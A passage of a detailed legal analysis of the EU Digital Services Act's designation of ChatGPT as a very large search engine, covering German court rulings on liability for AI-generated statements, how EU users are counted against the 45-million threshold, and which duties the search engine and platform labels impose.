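The judges held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post, because Grok described its statements as based on facts and readers would therefore not discount the claim. The company was responsible for Grok's statements as operator of the account, and had at least adopted them by presenting them there. The short order does not discuss the DSA's exemptions, so it is only indirect evidence on The Next Web's argument. But the judges attributed Grok's reply to the company behind Grok even though the reply appeared on X, a designated platform.

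LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, addressed the exemptions directly on 28 May 2026. Two related publishing companies had complained about AI Overviews, Google's summaries above its search results. When someone entered the name of one publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting overview began with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. It linked the publishers to companies they had no connection with, and cited a law firm's article that did not mention them.

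Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. Under earlier German case law, a search engine has to act on an unlawful result only after someone has alerted it to an obvious infringement. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had justified this rule on the grounds that there is so much material online that people could not use it without search engines.

The Munich judges held that this reasoning did not extend to AI Overviews. Google had summarised and evaluated the results in its own words and structure. Above all, the overview contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google could have checked its text against those pages, and ordinary links were enough for people to find their way around the internet. The judges also thought that accepting Google's argument would leave a gap in protection, because the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites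 over claims that those websites had never made.

Google replied that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument because the overview was a complete statement that readers could understand without looking further. The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words* reported that studies found barely 1% of users click on a source in an AI Overview.

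The judges concluded that Google was directly responsible and could not rely on the exemption in Article 6(1) of the DSA, because it was not acting only as a host. They did not need to rule on the exemption, since the publishers wanted an injunction, not damages, and the judges had already noted that Article 6(4) leaves courts free to order a provider to stop an infringement. A later court could therefore treat that part of the ruling as unnecessary to the result, but it is still a considered answer to the question that The Next Web raised.

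The court examined what Google had done with the information and did not rely on Google Search's status as a designated search engine, which it has held since 2023. Google lost both the hosting exemption and the more lenient treatment that German law gives to search engines.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, on an Oxford law faculty blog, Vetrugno argues that two other German rulings support the same conclusion. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a company could be liable for an AI Overview under competition law. In May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno sees a convergence across different branches of law.

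That may prove right, but these are a handful of rulings from one country, and the Hamburg and Munich decisions were both interim. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google said in June it would appeal against the Munich ruling, which was not yet final. Courts elsewhere in the EU do not have to follow German judges, but they are likely to read what the Munich court wrote about Articles 4 to 6, because those articles are the same in every member state.

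In June 2026 The Next Web reported that a court had ruled on whether Google was responsible for a sentence its model wrote, and had refused it the DSA's protection for hosts. The Next Web's September article describes the same protection as an advantage, but says that "some regulator, somewhere" would have to decide whether a company is responsible for such a sentence.

### One false statement with two origins

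Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about Maria Keller, an imaginary scientist, and it wrongly answers that she falsified the results of a drug trial. She sues OpenAI for damages.

In the first version, ChatGPT has searched the web and copied the accusation word for word from a blog. This version is better for OpenAI because someone else wrote the sentence, but none of the exemptions fits easily. ChatGPT selected the sentence, which a mere conduit may not do. A caching service may keep a copy only to pass information on more efficiently, whereas ChatGPT took one sentence from a page to answer a question. The hosting exemption would require OpenAI to store the sentence at the blogger's request, but the blogger only published it on a website.

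OpenAI's best argument would be that a quotation with a link to the blog is no different from an extract in an ordinary list of search results. If a German court agreed, it might apply the lenient rule for search engines, under which OpenAI would be liable only if it ignored a notice of an obvious infringement. This protection comes from German case law on search engines, and a platform label would not strengthen it.

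The argument is weaker if ChatGPT rewrites the accusation. In Munich, Google pointed to customer reviews that complained about the publishers' service. The judges replied that Google had made such claims its own by making statements that did not appear in the reviews in that form. They also found that Google had not shown the claims to be true, since a few reviews by unknown users proved little. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could be responsible for even an accurate paraphrase of the blog.

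In the second version, no web page accuses Keller of anything. The model invented the accusation, perhaps by confusing her with another scientist. Because the user provided only a question and no website owner provided the claim, OpenAI is the only possible source, and recital 18 rules out the exemption. This is close to what happened in Munich, where Google's system had connected the publishers with certain companies even though the linked pages made no such connection.

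Neither result changes if the Commission calls ChatGPT a platform. The hosting exemption in Article 6 would help OpenAI if a user instead wrote the accusation against Keller, pasted it into a conversation and shared the link, because the user would have provided the sentence and asked OpenAI to store it. OpenAI could rely on the exemption until it learned that the sentence was illegal. But Article 6 covers any host, so OpenAI would have this defence under the search engine label too.

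If Keller complains, OpenAI can delete a shared conversation. An invented accusation is harder to remove, because ChatGPT may produce it again in different words. By the time of the Munich ruling, Google's overviews had changed, and one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court still granted the injunction, because Google had not given a binding promise to stop and its algorithms might show the false claims again.

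Keller could bring a claim under the GDPR, which the Munich publishers could not do because they were companies. After *Russmedia*, OpenAI could not use the hosting exemption as a defence against such a claim.

She would not win automatically. The Munich publishers failed on two points. They had not disproved a claim that they worked with a particular debt collection company, and the court did not consider the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it. The other statement they complained about did not appear in the overviews. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs, and the publishers paid the rest.

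### Did the Commission choose the label for this reason?

No public source shows that it did. The Next Web's September article cites a member of the European Parliament, a law professor and a digital rights campaigner on other points, but it does not attribute the safe harbour argument to any of them.

Officials may have considered the legal argument despite its flaws. They may have expected OpenAI's lawyers to use a platform label in court, and preferred to avoid the dispute even if OpenAI would probably have lost. But even if the argument had been sound, the Commission might not have thought of it.

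Other explanations have more evidence. Tech Policy Press noted in October 2025 that OpenAI had reported user figures only for ChatGPT's search feature, and a Commission source had already compared ChatGPT with a search engine. Burges Salmon also interprets the August designations as based on what each service does.

The full decision could still support The Next Web's account. In it, the Commission has to explain why ChatGPT is an intermediary service, so it may have to address who provides the information in the answers. If the Commission also explains that it rejected the platform label to keep OpenAI from claiming the hosting exemption, that would be the first direct evidence of that motive.

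## How ChatGPT's EU users were counted against the threshold

A service's size determines whether it enters the DSA's top tier, but doesn't affect the liability exemptions. OpenAI counted ChatGPT's users itself and included only people who used the search function. Even that partial count was about three and a half times the threshold of 45 million users when the Commission designated ChatGPT.

### Why the threshold is 45 million

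Legislators set the threshold at a tenth of the EU's population because a service that reaches so many people may pose risks with a disproportionate impact in the Union, according to recital 76 of the act, quoted in the General Court of the European Union's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025). When it drafted the law, the Commission also considered qualitative criteria, such as a service's effect on society and the economy, but decided that judging services case by case would take longer, cost more and create legal uncertainty.

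A provider calculates the monthly average it has to publish by counting the different people who used the service in each of the past six months, adding the six monthly counts and dividing by six. Someone who used the service in only one of those months therefore counts as one sixth of a user in the average.

### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT search

OpenAI shows only the latest figure on its DSA page, so the earlier ones come from press reports. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* took the 11.2 million figure from an archived screenshot, and Search Engine Land quoted OpenAI's statement of 41.3 million. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the figure of about 159 million on 27 April 2026.

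| Period | Average monthly active recipients in the EU | Multiple of the threshold | Change from the previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 | – |
| Six months to 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 | +269% |
| Six months to 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 | +192% |
| Six months to 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 | +32% |
| Six months to 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 | +17% |

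The figure of 11.2 million is a poor base for measuring growth, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT search only in October 2024. The average for the six months to March 2025 was 41.3 million, which was 3.7 million short of the threshold. Use was growing fast, so more than 45 million people had probably used ChatGPT search in March 2025 alone, but the threshold applies to the six-month average. The next figure was almost three times as high. Growth has slowed since then, and the latest figure is equal to about 41% of the EU's population.

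### Who counts as an active recipient

Article 3(q) covers people who have submitted a query and been exposed to indexed information. Under recital 77, providers should count each person once, however often they use the service in the period. A researcher who asks ChatGPT about CCR8 drugs every morning in May counts as one active recipient for May, as does someone who looks up a single train time.

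Under recital 77 of the Digital Services Act, OpenAI should, "where possible", count someone who uses ChatGPT on both a phone and a laptop as one user. This is easy if the person signs in to the same account on both devices. But people can also use ChatGPT search without signing in, and OpenAI may then count one person twice. The act does not require providers to track individuals to avoid this. OpenAI can also undercount, for example when a family shares one computer and looks like a single user.

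Under Recital 77, an active recipient need not be a registered user, so providers cannot count only account holders. Logged-out use can be substantial. For LinkedIn, the European Commission's register lists 45.2 million logged-in users, barely above the threshold, and separately 132.5 million logged-out site visits. The two numbers cannot be added together because one person can make many visits. OpenAI publishes a single number and does not explain how it treats people who are not signed in.

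It is also unclear from OpenAI's page whether the count includes people for whom ChatGPT searched the web without being told to. Article 3(q) does not require an intention to search. A researcher who asks about new CCR8 drugs and receives facts and links from the web has submitted a query and seen indexed information, even without selecting Search. The Commission designated ChatGPT itself as the search engine, so on its view a prompt to ChatGPT can be a query to a search engine even if the researcher meant to ask a chatbot. People who trigger automatic searches should therefore count.

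It is less clear whether a user counts when ChatGPT searches, finds nothing useful and answers from its training. That user has submitted a query but may have seen nothing from the index. OpenAI would have to examine the answers as well as its search logs to exclude such cases, and it has not said whether it does.

### People who use ChatGPT without search

OpenAI's figure of 185.6 million leaves out anyone who used ChatGPT during a month without using its search function. A student who only asks for help with essays is not counted unless ChatGPT searches the web for one of the answers. If OpenAI counted correctly, the total number of ChatGPT users in the EU must be higher, but OpenAI's DSA page does not give that total.

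The figure of 159.1 million beside the name "ChatGPT" in the Commission's register counts only EU users of ChatGPT's search, but it could be mistaken for the total number of ChatGPT users in the EU. ChatGPT reached the threshold either way, because its search users alone exceed 45 million. The Commission had likewise needed only the users of Channels to designate WhatsApp.

### How ChatGPT compares with other designated services

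The register of 6 November 2026 still gave ChatGPT's figure for the six months to March.

| Service | Label | Average monthly active users in the EU | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | Search engine | 364 million | 8.1 |
| ChatGPT | Search engine | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| Bing | Search engine | 119 million | 2.6 |
| Reddit | Platform | 57.2 million | 1.3 |
| Roblox | Platform | 46.6 million | 1.04 |

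ChatGPT search had a third more users than Bing and fewer than half as many as Google. These comparisons are rough because the European Commission lists the figures providers report without endorsing them, and it notes that it may still assess the providers' methods. It can also reach its own conclusion, as it did for Pornhub, which the register lists only as having "above 45" million users.

ChatGPT would have fallen below the threshold of 45 million only if OpenAI had removed nearly three quarters of the 159.1 million people it counted. Small differences in method would therefore not have changed the result, though they could for Roblox, which would fall below the threshold if it had overcounted by 4%.

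The Commission has had its own doubts about whether the providers' figures are comparable. The yearly supervision fee depends partly on a service's user numbers, so a provider that counts generously may pay more. For the 2023 fees, the Commission replaced the providers' figures with estimates based on data from two outside companies, SensorTower and Similarweb. TikTok challenged its fee, and in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted that the Commission could use a common method. But the court annulled the fee decision because the Commission had put the method in an annex when it should have adopted a delegated act, a type of supplementary law that the Parliament and the Council can block.

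The judges also held that "active recipients" has the same meaning for fees as for designation. The Commission may adopt a delegated act on counting users for designation too, but Article 33(3) does not require it to. In August 2026, Brandstätter wrote in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* that the lack of a clear method could decide whether smaller and hybrid services cross the threshold. ChatGPT is a hybrid service, but it is far too large for this to affect its designation.

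### Zalando and the people who only looked

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, brought the main court case on how to count the users of a service that falls only partly under the act. It sells products itself and lets other companies sell on its website through a Partner Programme. The General Court held that only the Partner Programme is an online platform, because Zalando's own product information does not come from a user of its service.

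Zalando's website had more than 83 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), Zalando claimed that only about 30 million of them were users of its partner side, an estimate based on the value of the partners' sales.

The judges rejected Zalando's estimate on 3 September 2025. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) explains that recital 77 supports counting people who were exposed to information, because engagement with a service is not limited to clicking or buying. Someone who looks at a partner's shoes without buying them has still seen the partner's information. For some products, Zalando used the same page for its own and its partners' sales, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing, for example, a size. Zalando could not separate the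 people who had seen partners' information from those who had not, so the Commission was entitled to count all 83 million.

Zalando also argued that the rules were too vague without an official counting method. The judges replied that the act lets each provider choose a reliable method that suits its service and does not underestimate its users. They would have allowed Zalando to count only people exposed to partners' information if it could reliably identify them. Zalando now reports 74.5 million monthly users for its own retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content, but the Commission still lists it as a very large platform.

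Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation* notes that the ruling affects how all hybrid platforms count their users. The court was interpreting the definition for platforms, but the definition for search engines also depends on exposure. If a chatbot provider could not separate users who had seen search results from those who had not, the Commission could try to count all of them. OpenAI avoided this problem by publishing a separate figure for search.

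Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice on 13 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). It argues, among other things, that the judges wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof (MLex, *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal*, 2026). Even if Zalando wins on those points, OpenAI would gain little, because the Commission did not have to presume how many people used ChatGPT search.

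### Amazon's challenge to the threshold itself

Amazon did not dispute that its store had more than 45 million users. It argued that the threshold was unlawful because it placed heavy duties on marketplaces that posed no systemic risks. Unlike banks, Amazon argued, online shops do not form a connected system in which one failure can spread to others. It also argued that dangerous and counterfeit goods were more common on small marketplaces.

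The General Court of the European Union rejected these arguments on 19 November 2025. In the act, a systemic risk is a risk to society as a whole, so it does not matter whether marketplaces form a system. A marketplace with more users also gives more people access to any dangerous product sold there. The judges agreed that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, but found the interference justified. Legislators have wide discretion in this area, and a court will overturn their choice only if it is "manifestly inappropriate".

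Amazon has appealed the ruling (Tar, *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, 2026). The Commission won the case but has also appealed, because the judges let Amazon use a plea of illegality against certain provisions of the act (MLex, *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission*, 2026). A plea of illegality is an argument that the law behind a decision is itself invalid. If the Commission succeeds, companies may find it harder to attack the top layer's duties when they challenge a designation.

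### What these cases would have meant for OpenAI

OpenAI has probably missed the deadline to challenge its designation, but the two judgments suggest that a challenge based on size would have failed. After Amazon lost its case, OpenAI could not have expected the General Court to accept that 45 million users is an arbitrary threshold or that chatbots pose too few risks to belong in the top tier.

OpenAI's best argument about the count would have concerned the word "indexed" in Article 3(q). It could have said that few or no users are active recipients, because they see text written by ChatGPT and not the indexed pages. But ChatGPT's search answers often include links and facts from those pages, and in *Zalando*, seeing a partner's product name, description or photograph was enough for exposure. OpenAI's argument would also have been more about whether ChatGPT is a search engine than about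 the count, since it would apply equally to a service with 10 million users.

*Zalando* would have been more useful in a dispute over whether ChatGPT is an intermediary, and both sides could have cited it. Zalando argued that its partner side was not an intermediary service because it edited and supplemented the sellers' descriptions and images. The judges held that the information still came at least partly from the sellers. The Commission could make the same argument about a drug company's press release that ChatGPT paraphrases.

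OpenAI could reply that Zalando's partners gave Zalando their information, whereas most website owners have no dealings with OpenAI. It could also point out that the judges did not count Zalando's own product information as hosted content. A sentence that ChatGPT invents is more like that information than like a partner's edited description.

### How a designation ends

The Commission ended its designation of Stripchat, a pornography streaming site, on 27 May 2025, after the site had stayed below the threshold for the required uninterrupted year. It had designated the site on 20 December 2023. Stripchat asked for the designation to be ended, and the Commission assessed its user numbers before agreeing, according to the Commission's *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content under the DSA*. The additional duties stopped applying four months after the decision.

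The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms* notes that Stripchat still has the general duties of an online platform. The Commission opened an investigation into the site on the day it ended the designation, and issued preliminary findings in March 2026.

Stripchat's operator, Technius, has separately asked the EU judges to annul the original designation. According to MLex, Technius argues that new user data show the site never belonged in the top tier. An annulment would remove the designation from the start, whereas the termination only released Stripchat from future duties.

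ChatGPT is unlikely to leave the top tier in this way soon. It would have to lose about 76% of the search users OpenAI reported for the six months to September 2026 and then stay below 45 million for a year.

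## What the search engine label requires, compared with the platform label

As long as ChatGPT stays in the top tier, OpenAI has the duties of a very large search engine. If the Commission had classed ChatGPT as a platform, OpenAI would have had those duties and up to a dozen more articles to comply with. The Next Web nonetheless presented the platform label as an advantage for OpenAI because of liability.

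### Whom each article binds

Most articles that impose duties in the Digital Services Act (European Union, 2022) specify which providers they apply to. The comparison below assumes that the provider is too large to qualify for the small-company exemptions.

| Duty | Article | Very large search engine | Very large platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | 34 | Yes | Yes |
| Reduce those risks | 35 | Yes | Yes |
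| Pay for a yearly independent audit | 37 | Yes | Yes |
| Offer a recommender option without profiling | 38 | Yes | Yes |
| Publish an advertising repository | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Give regulators and researchers data | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Let people report illegal content | 16 | Only if also a host | Yes |
| Give reasons for removals and suspensions | 17 | Only if also a host | Yes |
| Report suspected threats to life or safety | 18 | Only if also a host | Yes |
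| Handle complaints and accept outside dispute settlement | 20–21 | No | Yes |
| Avoid manipulative design | 25 | No | Yes |
| Label advertisements and explain their targeting | 26 | No | Yes |
| Explain how recommender systems work | 27 | No | Yes |
| Protect minors | 28 | No | Yes |

The entries for Articles 16 to 18 depend on whether storing conversations makes ChatGPT a hosting service. OpenAI's auditor may have to take a position on this before any court does, because the yearly audit covers all the duties in Chapter III. OpenAI has to publish its risk assessment and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit report, so if the first audit takes a full year, both could appear as late as spring 2028.

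If ChatGPT were a platform and OpenAI suspended a user's account because of what the user typed, OpenAI would have to give its reasons and let the user complain free of charge for at least six months. It could not leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software, and the user could also take the dispute to a certified outside body. Because ChatGPT is a search engine and not a host, OpenAI only has to explain its restrictions in its terms and apply them diligently, objectively and proportionately.

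Article 18 could matter even more for a chatbot. It requires a host to promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting that someone is about to commit a crime that threatens a person's life. People confide in ChatGPT, so OpenAI may well come across such information, but the act requires OpenAI to report it only if ChatGPT is a host.

Some of the extra duties would have achieved little. For example, Article 16 requires hosts to make it easy for people to report the exact location of illegal content, such as its web address, but an answer that ChatGPT writes for one person has no public address.

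### Articles 26 and 28 in press accounts

On the day of the designation, PPC Land (2026) told advertisers that the "operative sections" were Articles 26, 28 and 39, and did not distinguish ChatGPT from Reddit and Roblox. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) had written in January that the act requires both platforms and search engines to label advertisements and explain why users see each one.

Of Articles 26, 28 and 39, only Article 39 applies to ChatGPT as a search engine. Articles 26 and 28 apply to "providers of online platforms". The omission of search engines is deliberate, since Article 24(2), in the same part of the act, names both platforms and search engines in its rule on publishing user numbers. Articles 26 and 28 could still apply to a part of ChatGPT, such as public GPTs, if that part counted as a platform in its own right.

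PPC Land also wrote that a service designated as a search engine must disclose its ranking parameters. Article 27 of the DSA contains such a duty, but Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* confirms that it does not apply to search engines, even very large ones. A separate law, the EU's 2019 regulation on platforms and their business users, introduced a similar duty for search engines. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* is more careful about advertising and lists only "advertising transparency" for very large search engines, which is accurate if it means the advertising repository.

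EU consumer law separately forbids search services from hiding paid placements, so OpenAI may not disguise advertisements as answers. The company can also comply voluntarily with much of Article 26. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, it labels its advertisements, keeps them separate from the answers and lets users open an "About this ad" explanation. It does not show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, or beside conversations about health or politics.

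OpenAI sets these policies itself and can change them. Article 26(3) bans platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people on sensitive data, such as their health or political opinions. PPC Land reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, confirmed that this ban applies even where the GDPR would make an exception. A platform therefore cannot target advertisements this way even with the user's consent. A search engine might be able to, because the GDPR generally allows companies to use sensitive data with explicit consent.

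### Recommending information in a single answer

Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that does not use profiling (reproduced in Prighter's *Article 38*). The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests or health.

Articles 38 and 39 must cover recommender systems and advertisements on very large search engines, because both articles name those search engines. The act, however, defines a recommender system as one "used by an online platform" and an advertisement as something "presented by an online platform". Read literally, these definitions would leave the two articles requiring nothing of search engines. Recital 75, quoted in Prighter's *Recital 75*, also applies the top layer's duties to search engines only "to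 the extent they are applicable". OpenAI could use this wording to argue that a particular part of ChatGPT does not recommend anything.

Bassini wrote in Il Sole 24 Ore that someone will have to clarify when a chatbot has a recommender system. Olaizola Rosenblat explains that this is difficult because, when ChatGPT searches the web, an algorithm selects which sources to fetch, use and cite, but the user receives one composed answer. Users can less easily tell what the system has prioritised in a paragraph than in a ranked list.

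The definition covers any automated system that suggests or prioritises specific information, including in response to a search. If someone asks for a restaurant in San Francisco and ChatGPT names four, the answer is much like a ranked list, because ChatGPT has chosen and ordered the restaurants. ChatGPT also prioritises information when it chooses which pages to cite. The definition fits poorly when ChatGPT explains from its training what CCR8 is, because it is not choosing among separate items to show the user.

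ChatGPT's memory feature is the clearest case of profiling, because it can turn a vegan's request for restaurants into a search for vegan ones. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks this should count as profiling, and that letting users turn memory off and use temporary chats could satisfy Article 38.

She also points out that users can reveal their job, an illness or their political views in a single conversation, and that ChatGPT uses these details in later answers even with memory off. An option that ignored everything the user had said earlier would make follow-up questions impossible. A more workable approach would separate what users ask ChatGPT to take into account from what it infers about them. A user who writes "I'm vegan, where should I eat?" has set a condition for the search. Recommending places because ChatGPT inferred from the tone of the messages that the user was lonely would be much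 closer to profiling.

Under the platform label, Article 27 would also have required OpenAI to explain in its terms the main criteria behind its recommendations and, if it offered several options, to let users switch between them where the recommendations appear. As a search engine, it can leave the choice in a settings menu. The Commission can still press for changes to the criteria through Article 35. Recital 88, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 88*, mentions correcting the criteria behind recommendations and making authoritative sources more visible.

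### Advertisements beside a conversation

ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe a week before its designation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced them only for users of the free version and the low-cost Go plan in 31 countries. They appear as sponsored cards below an answer.

Under Article 39 of the Digital Services Act, OpenAI will have to keep a public, searchable repository of these advertisements until a year after it last shows them. Each entry must include the advertisement, the advertiser, whoever paid for it if that was someone else, the dates it ran and the number of people it reached. If the advertisement was aimed at a particular group of users, the entry must also give the main criteria for including or excluding people. The repository must not contain personal data about the people who saw the advertisement. The Commission has already fined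 X partly for failures in its advertising repository, according to PPC Land.

Most of these entries are as simple for ChatGPT as for any other service. An advertiser that restricts an advertisement to people in Austria or to a list of its own customers has clearly chosen a group. OpenAI has introduced both kinds of targeting on its advertising platform.

"Context hints" are harder to classify. Advertisers use them to describe the conversations, topics or keywords their products may be relevant to, and OpenAI considers them when deciding where an advertisement appears. OpenAI does not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area, so the current conversation matters even more there. Olaizola Rosenblat expects OpenAI to resist, but she wants it to publish the hints for each advertisement so that outsiders can see whether a company asked to advertise to people describing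 health symptoms or relationship problems.

OpenAI could argue that a hint selects a conversation and not a group of people. The wording of Article 39 gives this argument some support, but accepting it would leave a large gap in the repository. A company that asks to appear in conversations about getting a newborn to sleep is trying to reach new parents, even if it never uses the word "parents". The Commission can settle the point by issuing guidelines on how repositories should work. Even if OpenAI does not have to publish the hints, Article 34 requires its risk assessment to consider how its systems for selecting advertisements affect systemic risks.

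### What researchers can request

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data. One, Article 40(12), lets researchers who meet certain conditions, including those at non-profit organisations, obtain data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface. Vermeulen and Lemoine, writing for Tech Policy Press, count this access among the advantages of the designation. It will probably provide much less data from ChatGPT, whose conversations are mostly private, than from Reddit.

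Article 40(4) gives researchers access to non-public data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and commit to publishing their results free of charge. For ChatGPT, they need approval from Coimisiún na Meán, which then sends OpenAI the request. The research must help to explain systemic risks in the EU or to judge whether the company's measures against them work.

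Vermeulen and Lemoine describe a study that researchers could repeat for ChatGPT. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, is using Article 40(4) to examine whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news websites. Researchers could ask how often ChatGPT retrieves each news site, how often it cites the site and how many users follow the link. OpenAI could provide these figures as totals, without handing over anyone's conversations.

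Research on whether ChatGPT gives dangerous advice to distressed users would be harder, because it might require the conversations. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for a change to a request if it lacks the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative, and Coimisiún na Meán decides. Early results from this process are discouraging. According to PPC Land, Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and researchers withdrew six.

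Researchers have the same two routes to data from platforms and search engines, but they would have had one more source if ChatGPT had been classed as a platform. Platforms must send their reasons for removals and suspensions to a public database run by the Commission, and these records would have shown how OpenAI enforces its rules on users' content.

### A feature that keeps a teenager awake

Suppose OpenAI adds a feature to make conversations last longer. When a user says goodnight, ChatGPT replies that it will be lonely and offers to tell a secret if the user stays. Lena, a 15-year-old user, talks to it until three in the morning and falls asleep at school.

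If ChatGPT were classed as a platform, Article 28(1) would apply directly. It requires platforms accessible to minors to take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Either the Commission or Coimisiún na Meán could enforce this duty without showing that a feature posed a risk to society, and the duty would apply even without a designation.

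Article 25 also forbids platforms from manipulating users through the design of their interfaces, and the feature fits that description well. But the ban excludes practices already covered by the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. ChatGPT is a commercial service for consumers, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that the directive covers the feature and Article 25 therefore does not. The directive would apply under either label.

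Under the search engine label, Lena's case falls under Articles 34 and 35, because the feature is a design choice that could harm minors. OpenAI has to assess the feature before releasing it if it is likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. Article 35's measures include changing a service's design, verifying users' ages and adding parental controls. Bassini thinks the Commission could also require emergency mechanisms inside ChatGPT for users in immediate danger.

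The Commission could therefore get the feature removed or switched off for minors under either label. One teenager's tiredness is not a systemic risk, but OpenAI would be offering the same feature to millions of people, so the Commission could check whether it affected many other users in the same way. Article 35 would be much less useful if Lena had received a single harmful answer that ChatGPT was unlikely to repeat. Article 28, like Article 35, leaves the company some choice of measures, so the two articles differ less in practice than they appear to.

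According to PPC Land, the Commission has already used the act to fine Temu for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, and in July 2026 it issued preliminary findings on addictive design at Instagram and Facebook. The Temu case took almost 19 months from the opening of proceedings to the fine, and the act sets no deadline.

Lena's case would depend more on the Commission under the search engine label, because Coimisiún na Meán cannot enforce Articles 34 and 35 itself. OpenAI could also argue that the designation does not cover ChatGPT's requests for Lena to stay, because they appear during an ordinary conversation, not a web search. The Commission would not face this objection under a platform label covering the whole chatbot.

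## Which parts of ChatGPT the designation covers

The Commission can use Articles 34 and 35 to help a teenager like Lena only if ChatGPT's ordinary conversations are part of the designated service or closely connected to it. The Commission named ChatGPT without listing any features, and its phrase "hybrid service" can be read narrowly or broadly.

### The narrow and wide readings

On the narrow reading, the Commission designated only the search function. Eliza Gkritsi and Pieter Haeck reported for Politico that the designation leaves the chatbot's conversations largely uncovered, and The Next Web based its article of 4 September on their report. This reading fits the legal definition of a search engine, since answers produced without web access probably do not meet it. It also fits the service-by-service approach of recital 15.

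The wide reading has two versions. In the first, the Commission designated all of ChatGPT, so OpenAI has to assess the risks of everything ChatGPT does. In the second, only the search function counts as the search engine, but OpenAI also has to assess the risks of conversation because it is a "related system" under Article 34(1). Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest the second version in Tech Policy Press, but they also observe that the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions.

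The wording of the announcement slightly favours the view that the designation covers all of ChatGPT, because the European Commission wrote that ChatGPT "qualifies as an online search engine" rather than naming ChatGPT search. But the name in a designation does not determine its scope. The Commission designated Zalando under the name of the whole shop, but the General Court held that only the Partner Programme was a platform.

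Legal scholars have been cautious about the designation's scope. Bassini wrote in Il Sole 24 Ore that only some of ChatGPT's features work like a search engine, so it remains open whether the Commission will apply the act to those features or to the whole service. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, a statement for the Science Media Center Germany, said that chatbots are a kind of search engine to the extent that they search the web and use what they find in their answers. This leans towards applying the act only to the search features. However, Mast was explaining why the label is defensible rather than how far the duties reach, and he also wants the risk assessment to consider how people in the EU use ChatGPT.

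### A conversation about a local election

Under the narrow reading, according to The Next Web, the DSA should now apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the user discusses whom to vote for, where misinformation might come up. Users often do both in the same conversation.

Suppose Ana asks ChatGPT who is standing for her town council. ChatGPT searches the web and lists four candidates with links. She replies that she is worried about rents and asks whom she should vote for. ChatGPT answers without searching. It recommends one candidate and wrongly adds that a rival voted against new housing. Ana asks whether that is true, and ChatGPT searches the web to check. The next evening she writes that the election is making her anxious and that she has nobody else to talk to, and ChatGPT comforts her without searching.

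The table shows whether OpenAI would have to consider each kind of exchange in its risk assessment.

| Ana's message | Search only | Search and related systems | All of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who are the candidates? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whom should I vote for? | No | Probably | Yes |
| Is that claim true? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| I have nobody else to talk to | No | Uncertain | Yes |

The narrow reading is hard to apply to this conversation. When ChatGPT recommends a candidate, it may still be using the pages it found for Ana's first question, because earlier messages affect later answers. It is unclear whether that makes the recommendation a search result. ChatGPT also often decides automatically whether to search, so OpenAI could remove some questions from the act's scope by having it search less often, even if the answers became less reliable.

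OpenAI could still separate answers that use search from those that don't if it had to. It already publishes a count of people who use search, so it must have some way of telling when ChatGPT has searched. But an election risk assessment limited to search answers would cover the list of candidates and leave out the advice on choosing between them, which is more likely to influence Ana's vote.

The duties in Articles 34 and 35 concern risks to society, although The Next Web's examples could also suggest that the act regulates individual answers. On any of these readings, the Commission would not rule on what ChatGPT told Ana. It could ask whether OpenAI had tested how often ChatGPT makes false claims about candidates or favours particular parties, and what OpenAI had done about the results.

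### WhatsApp and Snapchat

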